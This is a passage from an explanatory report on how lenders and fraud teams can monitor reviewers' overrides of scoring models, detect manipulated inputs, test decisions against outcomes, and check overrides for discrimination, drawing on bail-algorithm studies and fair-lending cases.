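The adjustment can also flag someone whose overall rate looks normal. For a colleague with only 40 cases near the cut-off and 160 others, the expected number of overrides is 12.8 and the upper limit is about 23. If she makes 24, her overall rate is only 12%, but that is unusually high for the cases she had.

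The lender should adjust a reviewer's override rate only for features that she doesn't control, such as the score, the product and the size of the loan. Reason codes are unsuitable because she chooses them herself. Adjusting for the branch is also risky because it would hide the problem if a whole branch overrides too often. Assigning files at random within each type of work reduces the need for any adjustment.

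### Small samples and many comparisons

A reviewer with 40 cases a month has 200 after five months, and pooling them lowers her upper limit from 24% to 16.4%. But pooling also delays detection. If she changed her habits in the fourth month, the three earlier months of normal decisions will dilute the evidence.

A lender that wants to rank its reviewers can pull the rates from small samples towards the team's average by adding 100 imaginary cases to each reviewer's record, at the team's override rate of 10%. Suppose one reviewer has 8 overrides in 40 cases and another has 40 in 200, so both have a rate of 20%. The first now has 18 in 140, or 13%, and the second has 50 in 300, or 17%. The second rate stays higher because the larger sample is stronger evidence. The 100 is only an example, and a smaller number is better if reviewers' long-run rates differ widely.

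Comparing many reviewers produces false alarms. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a month and has a true rate of 10% has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of crossing either limit each month. A lender with 50 such reviewers will see about two false alarms a year. If the lender narrows the limits to two standard deviations, it will see two or three a month.

Breaking each reviewer's figures down by reason and product produces more false alarms. With fifty reviewers, five reasons and four products, there are 1,000 comparisons a month, which would produce about three false alarms even at the wider limits, and probably more because the samples are so small. The lender should choose its main comparisons in advance and respond to an alarm by reading a sample of the reviewer's files. If a false alarm led straight to a warning, reviewers would learn to avoid overrides, including justified ones.

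### A monthly report

The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners, says that banks typically track the performance of overrides by reason, channel, analyst and score band. Product is a useful addition. A lender's monthly report could open with the counts behind each rate, the approval rate in the referral band, and any change to the model, cut-off or band. It could then break the figures down as follows:

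| Breakdown | What to show |
|---|---|
| Reason | Number and value of overrides under each code, with approvals and refusals separate, and cases where no code fitted |
| Reviewer | Cases seen, overrides made, overrides expected for those cases, and control limits |
| Score range | Applicants, approvals and refusals in each 20-point range |
| Product | High-side and low-side rates for each type and size of loan |
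| Channel | The same rates for branches, website, brokers and dealers |

In the example, the lender approved 50 of the 2,500 applicants below the band, or 2%. The channel breakdown might show that 40 of them were among the 1,000 who applied through brokers and 10 were among the 1,500 who applied through branches. The rate would then be 4% for brokers and 0.7% for branches, a difference that the overall rate doesn't show.

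A lender's count of overrides may miss some decisions. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), Dan Immergluck, who researches access to credit, warned that lenders might leave discriminatory overrides to brokers and so record few or none themselves. The override report should therefore include exceptions that brokers make on the lender's behalf. It should also list applications that staff rescored after changing the data, and name the person who made each change.

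The OCC's handbook includes a sample report that lists "overrides approved" and "overrides denied" side by side in each score range. With a single cut-off, approvals and denials in the same range can't both be overrides, so the table makes more sense as a record of all applicants. If so, and if the cut-off is 650, the table implies a low-side override rate of 72 / 572, or 12.6%, and a high-side rate of 110 / 1,160, or 9.5%, though it lists neither.

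The sample report also gives a bad-loan rate of 100% for scores below 600, based on two loans. Printing the count beside every percentage prevents readers from overinterpreting such a figure.

According to the handbook, banks produce scorecard reports monthly or quarterly, depending on volume and risk. The 1997 bulletin noted that a small bank might need 6 to 12 months or longer to make enough loans for a valid analysis. Such a bank can still count overrides each month to catch missing records and sudden jumps, but it should wait for more cases before judging individual reviewers.

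### The 5% and 10% benchmarks

Bankers sometimes cite 5% or 10% as the highest acceptable override rate, but the evidence for either number is thin. In Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), a reader asked whether examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The newsletter replied that, according to "the word on the street", examiners at the OCC, at least, used this figure, but that it wasn't in their written procedures and lenders shouldn't treat it as a safe rule. It recommended an audit at 5% or even less, to catch problems early, but gave no data for either number.

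A post in a bankers' forum thread, *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, describes a bank that moved from loan officers' judgement to automated underwriting. For a six-month trial, the bank capped low-side overrides at 15% and high-side overrides at 10%. It then compared its loans with its expectations and cut the limits to 10% and 5%. Reviewing the limits after a trial was sensible, but an anecdote about one bank can't support a standard for others.

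Supervisors, including the OCC in 1997, have mostly let banks decide how many overrides to allow. The European guidance in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* does the same for banks' rating models.

The benchmarks are also ambiguous because they don't specify a denominator. The lender with 10,000 applicants has a low-side override rate of 2% if it leaves out the band, which meets both the 5% and 10% benchmarks. The OCC's method gives a low-side rate of 16.25%, which exceeds both. The lender's overall override rate is 7.7%, which meets the 10% benchmark but exceeds the 5% one.

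*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) offers a more principled way to set a ceiling on the override rate, the share of a model's grades that experts change. Tasche studied models that grade borrowers, typically companies or banks. He argued that if overrides are corrections, they shouldn't outnumber the model's mistakes.

To estimate those mistakes, he treats a grade as risky if it is more common among future defaulters than among other borrowers, and as safe otherwise. The model's *natural error rate* is the share of borrowers who default despite a safe grade or don't default despite a risky one.

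In the simplest case, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. The natural error rate is then the share of a bell curve that lies more than d/2 standard deviations below its average. If *d* is 1, that is 31%, and if *d* is 2, it is 16%. Tasche relates this to the *accuracy ratio*, a common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one:

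| Accuracy ratio | Natural error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 12% |

This is a good argument against a single benchmark for every lender, because reviewers have more mistakes to correct when the model is weak. But the percentages are far too high to use as targets. Tasche calls them upper bounds, since nobody can identify most of the mistakes in advance. In the earlier lending example, most applicants who score 555 would repay, so refusing one is usually a mistake in hindsight, but approving them all would still lose money.

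A lender can instead base its limit on its own override rate from a period when audits found its overrides sound. If it normally approves 2% of the 2,500 applicants who score below the cut-off each month, the upper control limit is about 2.8%, so a 3% trigger would rarely go off by chance. A lender with the same rate but only 250 such applicants a month would need a trigger of about 4.7%, or would need to measure over a longer period.

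FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests judging overrides by whether loans approved below the cut-off perform at least as well as those just above it, rather than by how frequent the overrides are. A lender that approves 8% of applicants below its cut-off and meets this test has a better case for its overrides than one that approves 2% and fails it.

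## Telling a model fault from a reviewer fault

An override rate measures how often reviewers disagree with the model, but not which of them is right. Suppose two lenders each approve 100 of the 2,000 applicants below their cut-off, so both have a low-side override rate of 5%. Both models gave those 100 applicants an average default probability of 16%. At the first lender 6 of them default, and at the second 24 do. The first lender made $24,000 on these loans and should ask what its reviewers know that its model leaves out. The second lost $84,000, and its reviewers appear to have done worse than if they had chosen at random.

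Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found the same problem in real decisions at American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied judges who use a risk score to decide which defendants to release before trial. Some judges improved on the algorithm's results when they overrode it, and others made them worse. But both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records.

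A steady override rate isn't reassuring either. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. Detention recommendations became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override the tool. A manager who watched only the override rate would have seen little sign of this drastic change.

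### Reading the pattern

The breakdowns in a monthly override report can narrow down the causes.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rise across all reviewers | Faulty data, new kinds of applicants, a new model that staff distrust, pressure from managers | Search the log for recent changes and rescore a sample of files by hand |
| Rise for one reviewer | Harder files, careless habits, a tie to a salesperson, or knowledge that colleagues lack | Compare her overrides with the number expected for her files, then have someone else review a sample blind |
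| Clustering on one reason or segment | A fact the model lacks or misreads, a code that reviewers pick out of habit, unequal treatment | Read the files and test the outcomes for that group |
| Clustering near the cut-off | Ordinary doubt about close cases, a badly placed cut-off, sales targets | Compare default rates on both sides and look for applications that staff scored repeatedly |
| Fall towards zero | A better model, reviewers who have stopped checking, an override form that takes too long, staff who change the inputs instead | Plant test cases, check the time spent per file, and read the scoring log |

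The last pattern is the easiest to mistake for good news. The FDIC treats an absence of exceptions as a sign that the lending policy may be too vague, but even a lender with a precise policy should worry that its reviewers are inattentive.

Overrides can also fall because reviewers feel watched. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A lender that announces an audit of overrides may see a similar drop, which would be weak evidence that its decisions had improved.

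A rise in overrides across the team may outlast the fault that caused it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, and cites research in which people relied on an algorithm less after it repeated the same mistake. Reviewers who spent March overriding scores because of a data error may keep overriding in April, when the scores are right again.

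Some clustering of overrides near the cut-off is normal because reviewers need less evidence there. An approval at 545 requires a fact that is twice as common among good borrowers as among defaulters, but at 560 a ratio of 1.2 is enough. The system's recommendation itself also influences decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend. Few overrides near a cut-off may therefore mean that reviewers are avoiding blame.

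### Testing approvals by their outcomes

A lender can test low-side overrides directly, because it made the loans and will see who repays. Suppose it approved 200 applicants with an average score of about 550. The model predicted that 32 of them (16%) would default within two years, but only 18 (9%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate is about 6% to 14%.

The interval excludes the model's predicted rate of 16%, so these borrowers did better than predicted. But it also includes the break-even rate of 10%, so the lender can't yet tell whether such approvals make money. The lender earned $12,000 on the 200 loans, but it would have made about $48,000 at the low end of the interval and lost about $48,000 at the high end. If the true rate is 9%, the lender would need about 3,100 loans to show that it is below 10%.

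The result also doesn't prove that the reviewers chose well. The model might be too pessimistic about everyone who scores 550, in which case approving applicants at random would have worked just as well. The random sample of applicants below the cut-off, described earlier, can separate these explanations. If randomly approved applicants at 550 default at a rate of 16%, the reviewers picked safer applicants than chance would have, but if they default at 9%, the reviewers added nothing and the model needs recalibrating. A sample of 200 would be just large enough to tell the two rates apart, and would cost about $72,000 if the model is right.

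The lender should compare loans of the same age, because loans made last month have had no time to default. If reviewers asked for a guarantor or cut the loan amount, those terms may explain part of the low default rate.

### Turning an override into a model variable

Breaking the 200 loans down by reason code may show what the reviewers knew:

| Reason code | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
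| Savings that cover six months of payments | 120 | 5 | 4% |
| All other codes | 80 | 13 | 16% |

The overrides for savings account for the whole improvement, and the 95% interval for their default rate, about 2% to 9%, is entirely below the break-even rate. The other overrides did no better than the model predicted, so the lender should stop allowing them unless one of the codes has a better record than the rest.

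The model gave borrowers with savings of this size odds of repayment of about 5.3 to 1, but their actual odds were 23 to 1, about 4.4 times as good. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the savings are worth about 43 points, which would lift an applicant from 550 to 593. Allowing for chance, they could be worth anything from about 18 to 67 points, but even 18 would take her past the cut-off.

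The lender shouldn't simply add 43 points for savings. It picked this code after seeing the results, and the best result among several codes is usually partly luck. The reviewers also chose which savers to approve and may have turned down some whose money had arrived the week before. The lender should first record savings for every applicant and check whether they predict repayment among borrowers whom the system approved automatically. If they do, the modeller can add savings as a variable, refit the model to set the points, and test it on loans that weren't used to build it. Applicants with savings will then pass without an override, and the override rate should fall because the model has improved.

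### When the outcome is missing

This test doesn't work for high-side overrides or upheld blocks because of selective labels. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a blocked payment stays unlabelled unless the customer confirms it or complains.

Leitão and colleagues note that some information survives, because the firm still sees how many cases each person declines and how many bad ones get through. If a computer assigns files at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix of applicants, and a lender can compare a lenient reviewer with a strict one:

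| Reviewer | Files | Refused | Defaults among those approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 20 | 49 | $294,000 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 100 | 43 | $282,000 |

The strict reviewer refused 80 more applicants and had 6 fewer defaults. Her extra refusals prevented $32,400 of losses but gave up $44,400 of profit on the other 74 applicants, a net loss of $12,000 for the lender. The lender can work this out without knowing which of the 80 would have defaulted. However, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 defaults between two equally good reviewers, so a real comparison needs tens of thousands of files or many reviewers pooled into groups.

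A second remedy is to approve a random share of the applicants whom reviewers refuse. If reviewers refuse 120 applicants above the cut-off each month, the lender could approve one in ten anyway, which gives it 144 loans in a year. If 29 of those borrowers default, the rate is 20%, with an interval of about 14% to 27%, and the refusals were right. The test would have cost the lender about $88,000. The lender should exclude cases with evidence of forgery, and it shouldn't tell reviewers in advance which refusals it will reverse, because they may take less care over them. Fraud teams have less freedom to do this, since the coming European rules will require banks to stop payments that they have good reason to suspect.

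A lender can also ask a credit bureau what happened to the people it refused. Suppose 60 of the 120 got a similar loan elsewhere within three months. Their repayment records are useful, but another lender picked those 60, so they were probably better risks than the rest. They may also have paid a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. These biases work in opposite directions, but the lender can't assume they cancel out.

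### What the bail study did

The bail study used random assignment and covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining defendants with the highest risk score for new crime and releasing everyone else. The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

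Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, so a direct comparison between the judges and the algorithm is impossible. The researchers overcame this in three steps:

1. Cases reached judges more or less at random within each shift, so each judge faced a similar mix of defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They then extended the line through those points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be missing. This gave an estimate of 14.7% misconduct if every defendant had been released.
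2. They repeated this for defendants at or below each of several risk scores. The results showed how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm alone released the safest 70%, 80% or 90% of defendants.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A judge who was merely more lenient than the algorithm would therefore match it, and only a judge who ranked defendants differently could do better or worse.

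On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone.

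The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Their skill appears to be real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges overreacted to striking events. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, but the better judges' rate hardly moved.

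The findings held up under several other definitions of misconduct and ways of setting the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cautions that 62 judges is a small sample and that the evidence on how the better judges used extra information is suggestive.

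Lenders can copy the method if a computer assigns their files at random and they have dozens of reviewers, some of whom approve nearly everyone. Without random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Lenders whose loans vary in size should measure profit instead of a simple default rate. Lenders shouldn't use the method to discipline individual reviewers, because the estimates for single judges were generally too noisy to identify who was good.

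Extending a straight line to a 100% release rate works less well for fraud teams. It was reasonable for the judges because misconduct hardly varied with their release rates. In the earlier fraud example, 15% of all alerts are frauds, but analysts release 82% of alerts and only 1.8% of those prove fraudulent. Almost all the fraud is in the alerts they uphold, so a straight line drawn through the release rates of good analysts would badly underestimate the overall fraud rate.

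The 90% figure doesn't apply to underwriters. These judges usually decided from a report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. An underwriter who can ask for bank statements has a better chance of learning something useful. Another trial points towards a fault in the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from a court that gave judges a risk assessment in randomly selected cases, and concluded that the tool's recommendations might be harsher than necessary.

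### Checking the reviewers

Outcomes take months to arrive, so a firm also needs quicker checks on how its reviewers work.

*Planted cases* are files with known answers that the firm mixes in with real ones. A good test contains a mistake that a careful reader would find, such as a payslip whose figures don't add up or a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with a similar name. An old loan that defaulted makes a poor test, because approving it may have been reasonable at the time. Some planted cases should have a plainly wrong score, since a reviewer who accepts it is showing automation bias. If a reviewer catches 14 mistakes out of 20, the rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the firm shouldn't base job decisions on one round of tests.

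In a *blind second review*, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the first decision. Some agreement occurs by chance. If two underwriters each approve 70% of files at random, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of them. If they agree on 65%, that is only 7 of the possible 42 points above chance, and an applicant's result depends heavily on who opens her file. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may share a mistaken belief or follow the same score. Leitão and colleagues warn that having every analyst review every case would divide a team's capacity by the number of analysts, so a random sample of about 5% is more practical.

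Firms can easily record how long an analyst spends on each case, but a short time doesn't necessarily mean a careless review. An analyst who closes an alert in 20 seconds may have recognised a monthly rent payment. The firm should have someone recheck a sample of her fastest decisions, and act only if they contain more mistakes than her slower ones. Setting a minimum time would achieve little, because she could leave the file open while she did something else.

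To find out what a reviewer thinks without the model, the firm can hide the score until she has recorded a provisional decision. She then sees the score and may change her mind. If she disagrees with the model on 100 files and switches to its answer on 95 of them, her reviews add little to the model's result. Other reviewers may rarely change their minds. *Man and machine* reports a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Hiding the score slows the work and may make a reviewer defend her first answer, so a firm could limit it to a random tenth of files.

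### When staff change the inputs

These checks will reveal little if staff get the result they want before the case reaches a reviewer. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's loan officers couldn't override a refusal, so the override rate was zero, but they could change the customer's details and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

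Loan officers used the system 1.83 times per application on average. Ratings ran from 1, the best, to 24, and the system rejected applicants rated worse than 14. Officers made more attempts when the first rating failed, and the number of attempts jumped at the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to 11 too.

In one case, an officer entered a €4,000 loan for a customer with debts of €23,000 and got a rating of 12, which failed. He raised her monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut her debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. He then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally he put them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

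Loans with more rating attempts defaulted more often than other loans with similar characteristics. A one-standard-deviation increase in attempts went with a 10–15% rise in the default rate. Defaults were also higher when officers made the attempts quickly, and when they lowered a customer's costs or debts, which are easier to falsify than income or assets. Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections, but those should make the ratings more accurate, so they would not explain the higher default rate.

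The officers had a reason to do this, because their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. The bank also kept their sales targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off, even though fewer customers could now pass. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

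The bank's main systems stored only the last attempt, so they showed a customer with debts of €10,000 and a passing rating. The researchers found the earlier attempts in one rarely used risk-management system. A lender should keep every attempt and count the applications that failed first and passed later, by officer and by the field that changed. It should also require a document for any change that turns a refusal into an approval. A limit of two attempts per application would help less, because an officer can work out on paper which figures will pass.

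### How overrides distort the model's data

Reviewers' decisions also affect the records that a firm uses to test and rebuild its model. The FDIC warns that this kind of human judgement can seriously compromise a model's results and its later validation.

The 200 low-side overrides could mislead an analyst who doesn't know that reviewers picked these borrowers. She may lower the cut-off to 550 because only 9% of the 200 defaulted. If the lender then approves 1,000 ordinary applicants at that score, it will expect to make $60,000 but will lose $360,000.

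High-side overrides have a similar effect above the cut-off. If reviewers refuse the riskiest applicants at a given score, the rest will repay more often than the model predicted, even if its prediction was right for the whole group. A lender that recalibrates the model to those results and then stops the reviews will have more defaults than it expects.

In fraud control, an analyst's decision can become the label used to train the next model. If the team in the earlier example records all 710 upheld alerts as fraud, including the 170 that involved honest customers, the next model will be trained to flag more people like those customers. Analysts will then seem to agree with the new model more often, partly because it reproduces their mistakes.

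Falsified inputs can also make a sound model look faulty. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate on their loans rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. They also found that a default model estimated from the bank's data lost its predictive power. A bank that rebuilt its model without changing the pay scheme would train the new one on the same unreliable records.

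A firm can prevent most of this by marking every override in its data and keeping the original inputs next to any corrected ones. It should validate the model on cases the system decided alone and on the random samples, and report overridden cases separately. It should also label confirmed fraud separately from blocks that an analyst upheld. Leaving out the overrides keeps a lender from treating a hand-picked group as representative of applicants below the cut-off, though it doesn't show how those applicants would behave.

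### An investigation from alarm to remedy

Suppose the example lender normally approves 50 of the 2,500 applicants who score below its cut-off each month, or 2%. In June it approves 115, or 4.6%, above its 3% trigger. The head of credit risk has five working days to review the files.

He starts with the log, which shows no change to the cut-off, the model or the way the lender counts overrides. The number of applicants is also normal. Eleven of the lender's twelve underwriters made more overrides than usual, so he looks for a common cause first.

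Sixty of the 115 approvals have a reason code that didn't exist in May. A supervisor added it because underwriters kept pressing the "no code fits" button for applicants who had bought clothes or furniture in instalments and paid on time. According to the files, the credit bureau began reporting these purchases as loans on 1 June. An applicant who paid for a sofa, a coat and a phone this way now appears to have three more loans than she did in May, so the model lowers her score.

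The underwriters may be right that these purchases are harmless, but the outcomes of the new loans won't be known for two years. He therefore asks the bureau which of the lender's past borrowers had made such purchases before the bureau began reporting them. The system had automatically approved 1,500 of these borrowers. Their old scores, which ignored the purchases, predicted a default rate of 6%, and 88 of them (5.9%) defaulted. The old scores were accurate, so the model is wrong to count the purchases as ordinary loans.

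The overrides show only part of the damage. When the lender rescores June's applicants without these entries, it finds that 140 of those below the cut-off would have passed. Underwriters approved 60 of them, but the lender wrongly refused the other 80.

The remaining 55 overrides are close to the usual total, but one underwriter made 18 of them. The expected number for her files is 6, and her upper control limit is about 13. A colleague reviews her 18 files blind, mixed with 18 from other underwriters. He would have approved 15 of the others' files but only 7 of hers. In 9 of hers, the attached document doesn't support the reason code, and all 9 came from the same broker.

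The lender therefore has two faults to correct. It tells the system to ignore the instalment entries until the modellers have rebuilt the variable, and invites the 80 refused applicants to apply again. It marks June's scores in its data so that nobody uses them to validate the model. It also suspends the underwriter's authority to approve applicants below the cut-off, checks the broker's other applications, and asks the underwriter for an explanation before deciding whether she was careless or had something to gain.

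If the override rate returns to about 2% in July, the diagnosis was probably right. If it stays near 4% even though the scores are now correct, the underwriters may still distrust the model after seeing it make the same mistake for a month. The head of credit risk should then show them the rescored files and plant a few cases with accurate scores before he looks for another fault in the model.

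## Unequal treatment through cut-offs and overrides

A lender's overrides can be profitable overall and still favour some groups of applicants over others. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because of their race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status for home loans.

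*Disparate treatment* means treating an applicant differently because of one of these characteristics. *Disparate impact* arises when a lender applies a neutral rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages one group without a sufficient business reason. Even a rule with a good reason can fail this test if another rule would serve the lender about as well with less unequal results.

### How unequal treatment gets in

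A lender that sets different cut-offs for men and women treats them differently. Applying the same cut-off to everyone, such as a score of 565, avoids this but may still have a disparate impact if, for example, 70% of white applicants pass and only 40% of Black applicants do.

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC reasoned that when a decision is based on the score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in similar situations, so giving them different decisions isn't disparate treatment. That defence is weaker when staff can affect the result by describing an applicant's circumstances subjectively before entering the data, helping some applicants but not others, or overriding the score.

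Help before scoring is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose two applicants would both score 558. A loan officer tells the first that paying off a store card would help, and she comes back a week later and scores 570. He gives the second no advice, and the system refuses the second application. Neither decision is an override, and both match the scores. The FDIC's *Fair Lending*, an appendix to its examination manual, therefore asks whether lenders tell staff not to discriminate when they let applicants explain bad information, accept other proofs of creditworthiness or waive a standard.

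Age is a partial exception, because a statistically validated scorecard may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones.

### How examiners compare files

Examiners start with the overrides that favoured the *control group*, the comparison group, such as white applicants. Under the August 2025 edition of the FDIC manual, they find the lowest score among that group's low-side overrides and the reasons for those approvals. They then check whether any of those reasons also applied to refused applicants from a protected group who had that score or higher.

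Suppose the lowest-scoring white applicant whom underwriters approved had a score of 552, and they approved the loan because the applicant's savings covered six months of payments. The examiner pulls the files of all Black applicants whom the lender refused at 552 or above. If one of them scored 560 and also had savings that covered six months of payments, the lender has to explain why it refused her.

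The reverse test starts with high-side overrides. If an underwriter refused a Black applicant with a score of 610 because she had changed jobs recently, the examiner looks for white applicants who scored 610 or lower, had also changed jobs recently, and got the loan.

Both tests look for a person with a weaker score who got a better answer on the same facts. They work only if the lender recorded specific reasons, which is another argument against "other" as a reason code. They can also miss differences in how much effort the underwriter made for each applicant. If the underwriter asked only the white applicant for savings statements, the Black applicant's file will have no record of savings to compare.

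### Override rates by group

With enough cases, a lender can also compare override rates. Here is an invented example for the lender with a cut-off of 565:

| Score | System's result | Overrides in group A | Overrides in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 to 554 | Refuse | 8 of 400 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| 555 to 564 | Refuse | 80 of 800 (10%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| 565 to 574 | Approve | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 27 of 300 (9%) |

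Below the cut-off, underwriters approved 7.3% of group A and 2.9% of group B. Part of that gap reflects group B's lower scores, but at group A's approval rate in each score range, group B would have had 38 approvals instead of 20. Just above the cut-off, group B had 27 refusals, compared with 12 at group A's rate. Chance alone would produce either of these differences less than once in 500 times.

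The table can't prove that underwriters discriminated. Group A may have had more applicants with large savings, or group B may have applied through a broker who sends incomplete files. The lender has to read the files to find out, and should be slow to accept the broker explanation if it chose the broker.

Equal rates can't prove fair treatment either. If group B's applicants had stronger evidence than group A's, approving 10% of each would hold group B to a higher standard. Underwriters may be demanding more of group B if its overrides default at 4% and group A's at 14%. But these rates could also differ under the same minimum standard if group B had a few exceptionally safe applicants.

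A lender needs to know each applicant's group before it can build such a table. American lenders report the race of home loan applicants under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. For other loans, they can collect it in a *self-test*, a study that creates data the lender wouldn't otherwise have. According to the FDIC, the results are privileged unless the lender discloses them, so examiners shouldn't ask for them.

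A fraud team can run a similar test on customers who turned out to be honest, comparing how often the system flagged customers in each group and how long analysts took to clear them. If the team leaves out customers who never answered its messages, it may miss the people it treated worst, such as those who don't speak the language of the messages.

### Associates National Bank: a cut-off that moved for one group

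In March 1999 the Justice Department sued Associates National Bank, a credit card bank, over its cut-offs. According to the *Complaint*, the bank offered a card through Unocal petrol stations in California, with application forms in English and Spanish. It coded the Spanish forms "Hispanic" and kept them in a separate computer file.

In January 1996 the bank lowered its cut-offs and raised its credit limits for people who applied in English. It didn't change them for people who applied in Spanish, who therefore needed higher scores until at least April 1997. The policy was intentional, according to the complaint. American Banker's *Docket* reported that the bank's lawyers said the violation was inadvertent and that they corrected it once they learned of it.

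The bank's history gives some support to the lawyers' account. American Banker's *Justice Sees Loan Bias In Associates' Card Business* reports that the bank had earlier lowered the qualifying score for its Hispanic outreach programme. If a bank keeps applications from a group it wants to help in a separate file and then updates only the main file, that group can end up with stricter terms. But the difference lasted more than a year, and someone comparing the two sets of cut-offs could have seen it in minutes.

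The bank settled in 2001 with a $1.5 million fund for hundreds of applicants and cardholders. The Justice Department called the suit its first lending discrimination case about consumer credit cards. A change log that lists every segment, including those a change doesn't affect, would make this mistake hard to overlook.

### Deposit Guaranty: overrides in both directions

The other 1999 case was about overrides. Deposit Guaranty National Bank, based in Mississippi, scored about two-thirds of its applications for home improvement loans, but its branch loan officers could override the scores in both directions. The Justice Department's *Complaint* against the bank says that officers applied their criteria inconsistently, documented them poorly and had too little supervision.

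Between 1995 and 1997 the bank refused 32.0% of African-American applicants and 8.9% of white ones. Those figures include the unscored loans and aren't adjusted for credit quality. After controlling for the bank's other neutral underwriting factors, the OCC found that African-American applicants for scored loans were still at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants.

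The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that African-American applicants had more high-side overrides (denials above the cut-off) and fewer low-side overrides (approvals below it) than similar white applicants. A bank that tracked only low-side overrides would have missed the disparity in denials.

The bank denied the allegations and said the gap had non-discriminatory causes. It settled before trial, so no court tested the statistics. It agreed to pay $3 million, based on an estimated $12,000 for each of about 250 refused applications. Its new owner had already taken discretion away from the branches. Under the agreement, senior underwriters gave every refusal a second review, and only a few senior managers could make policy overrides. The bank also limited the percentage of overrides.

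The Justice Department was investigating another lender over similar overrides, according to *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (2000). In a later case against BancorpSouth, the department alleged that loan officers' wide discretion from 2011 to 2013 led the bank to reject African-American mortgage applicants at significantly higher rates than white applicants.

### Earnest: discretion without a record

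Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in 2025 with Earnest, an online student lender that used AI models to recommend approvals and interest rates. The state attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* says that Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations on both approvals and interest rates on their own.

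Earnest gave its underwriters a five-page list of factors but no guidance on how to weigh them against each other. An underwriter could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the applicant's score would have meant a higher rate. One manual adjustment could lift an application over the threshold. According to the Attorney General, some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest had no written policy on making exceptions and did not routinely record them.

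Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement document gives no override rates by race, so it is evidence of poor control over overrides but not of how much bias they contained. Without records, neither Earnest nor the state could easily have measured that bias. The payment also covered other claims, including that Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

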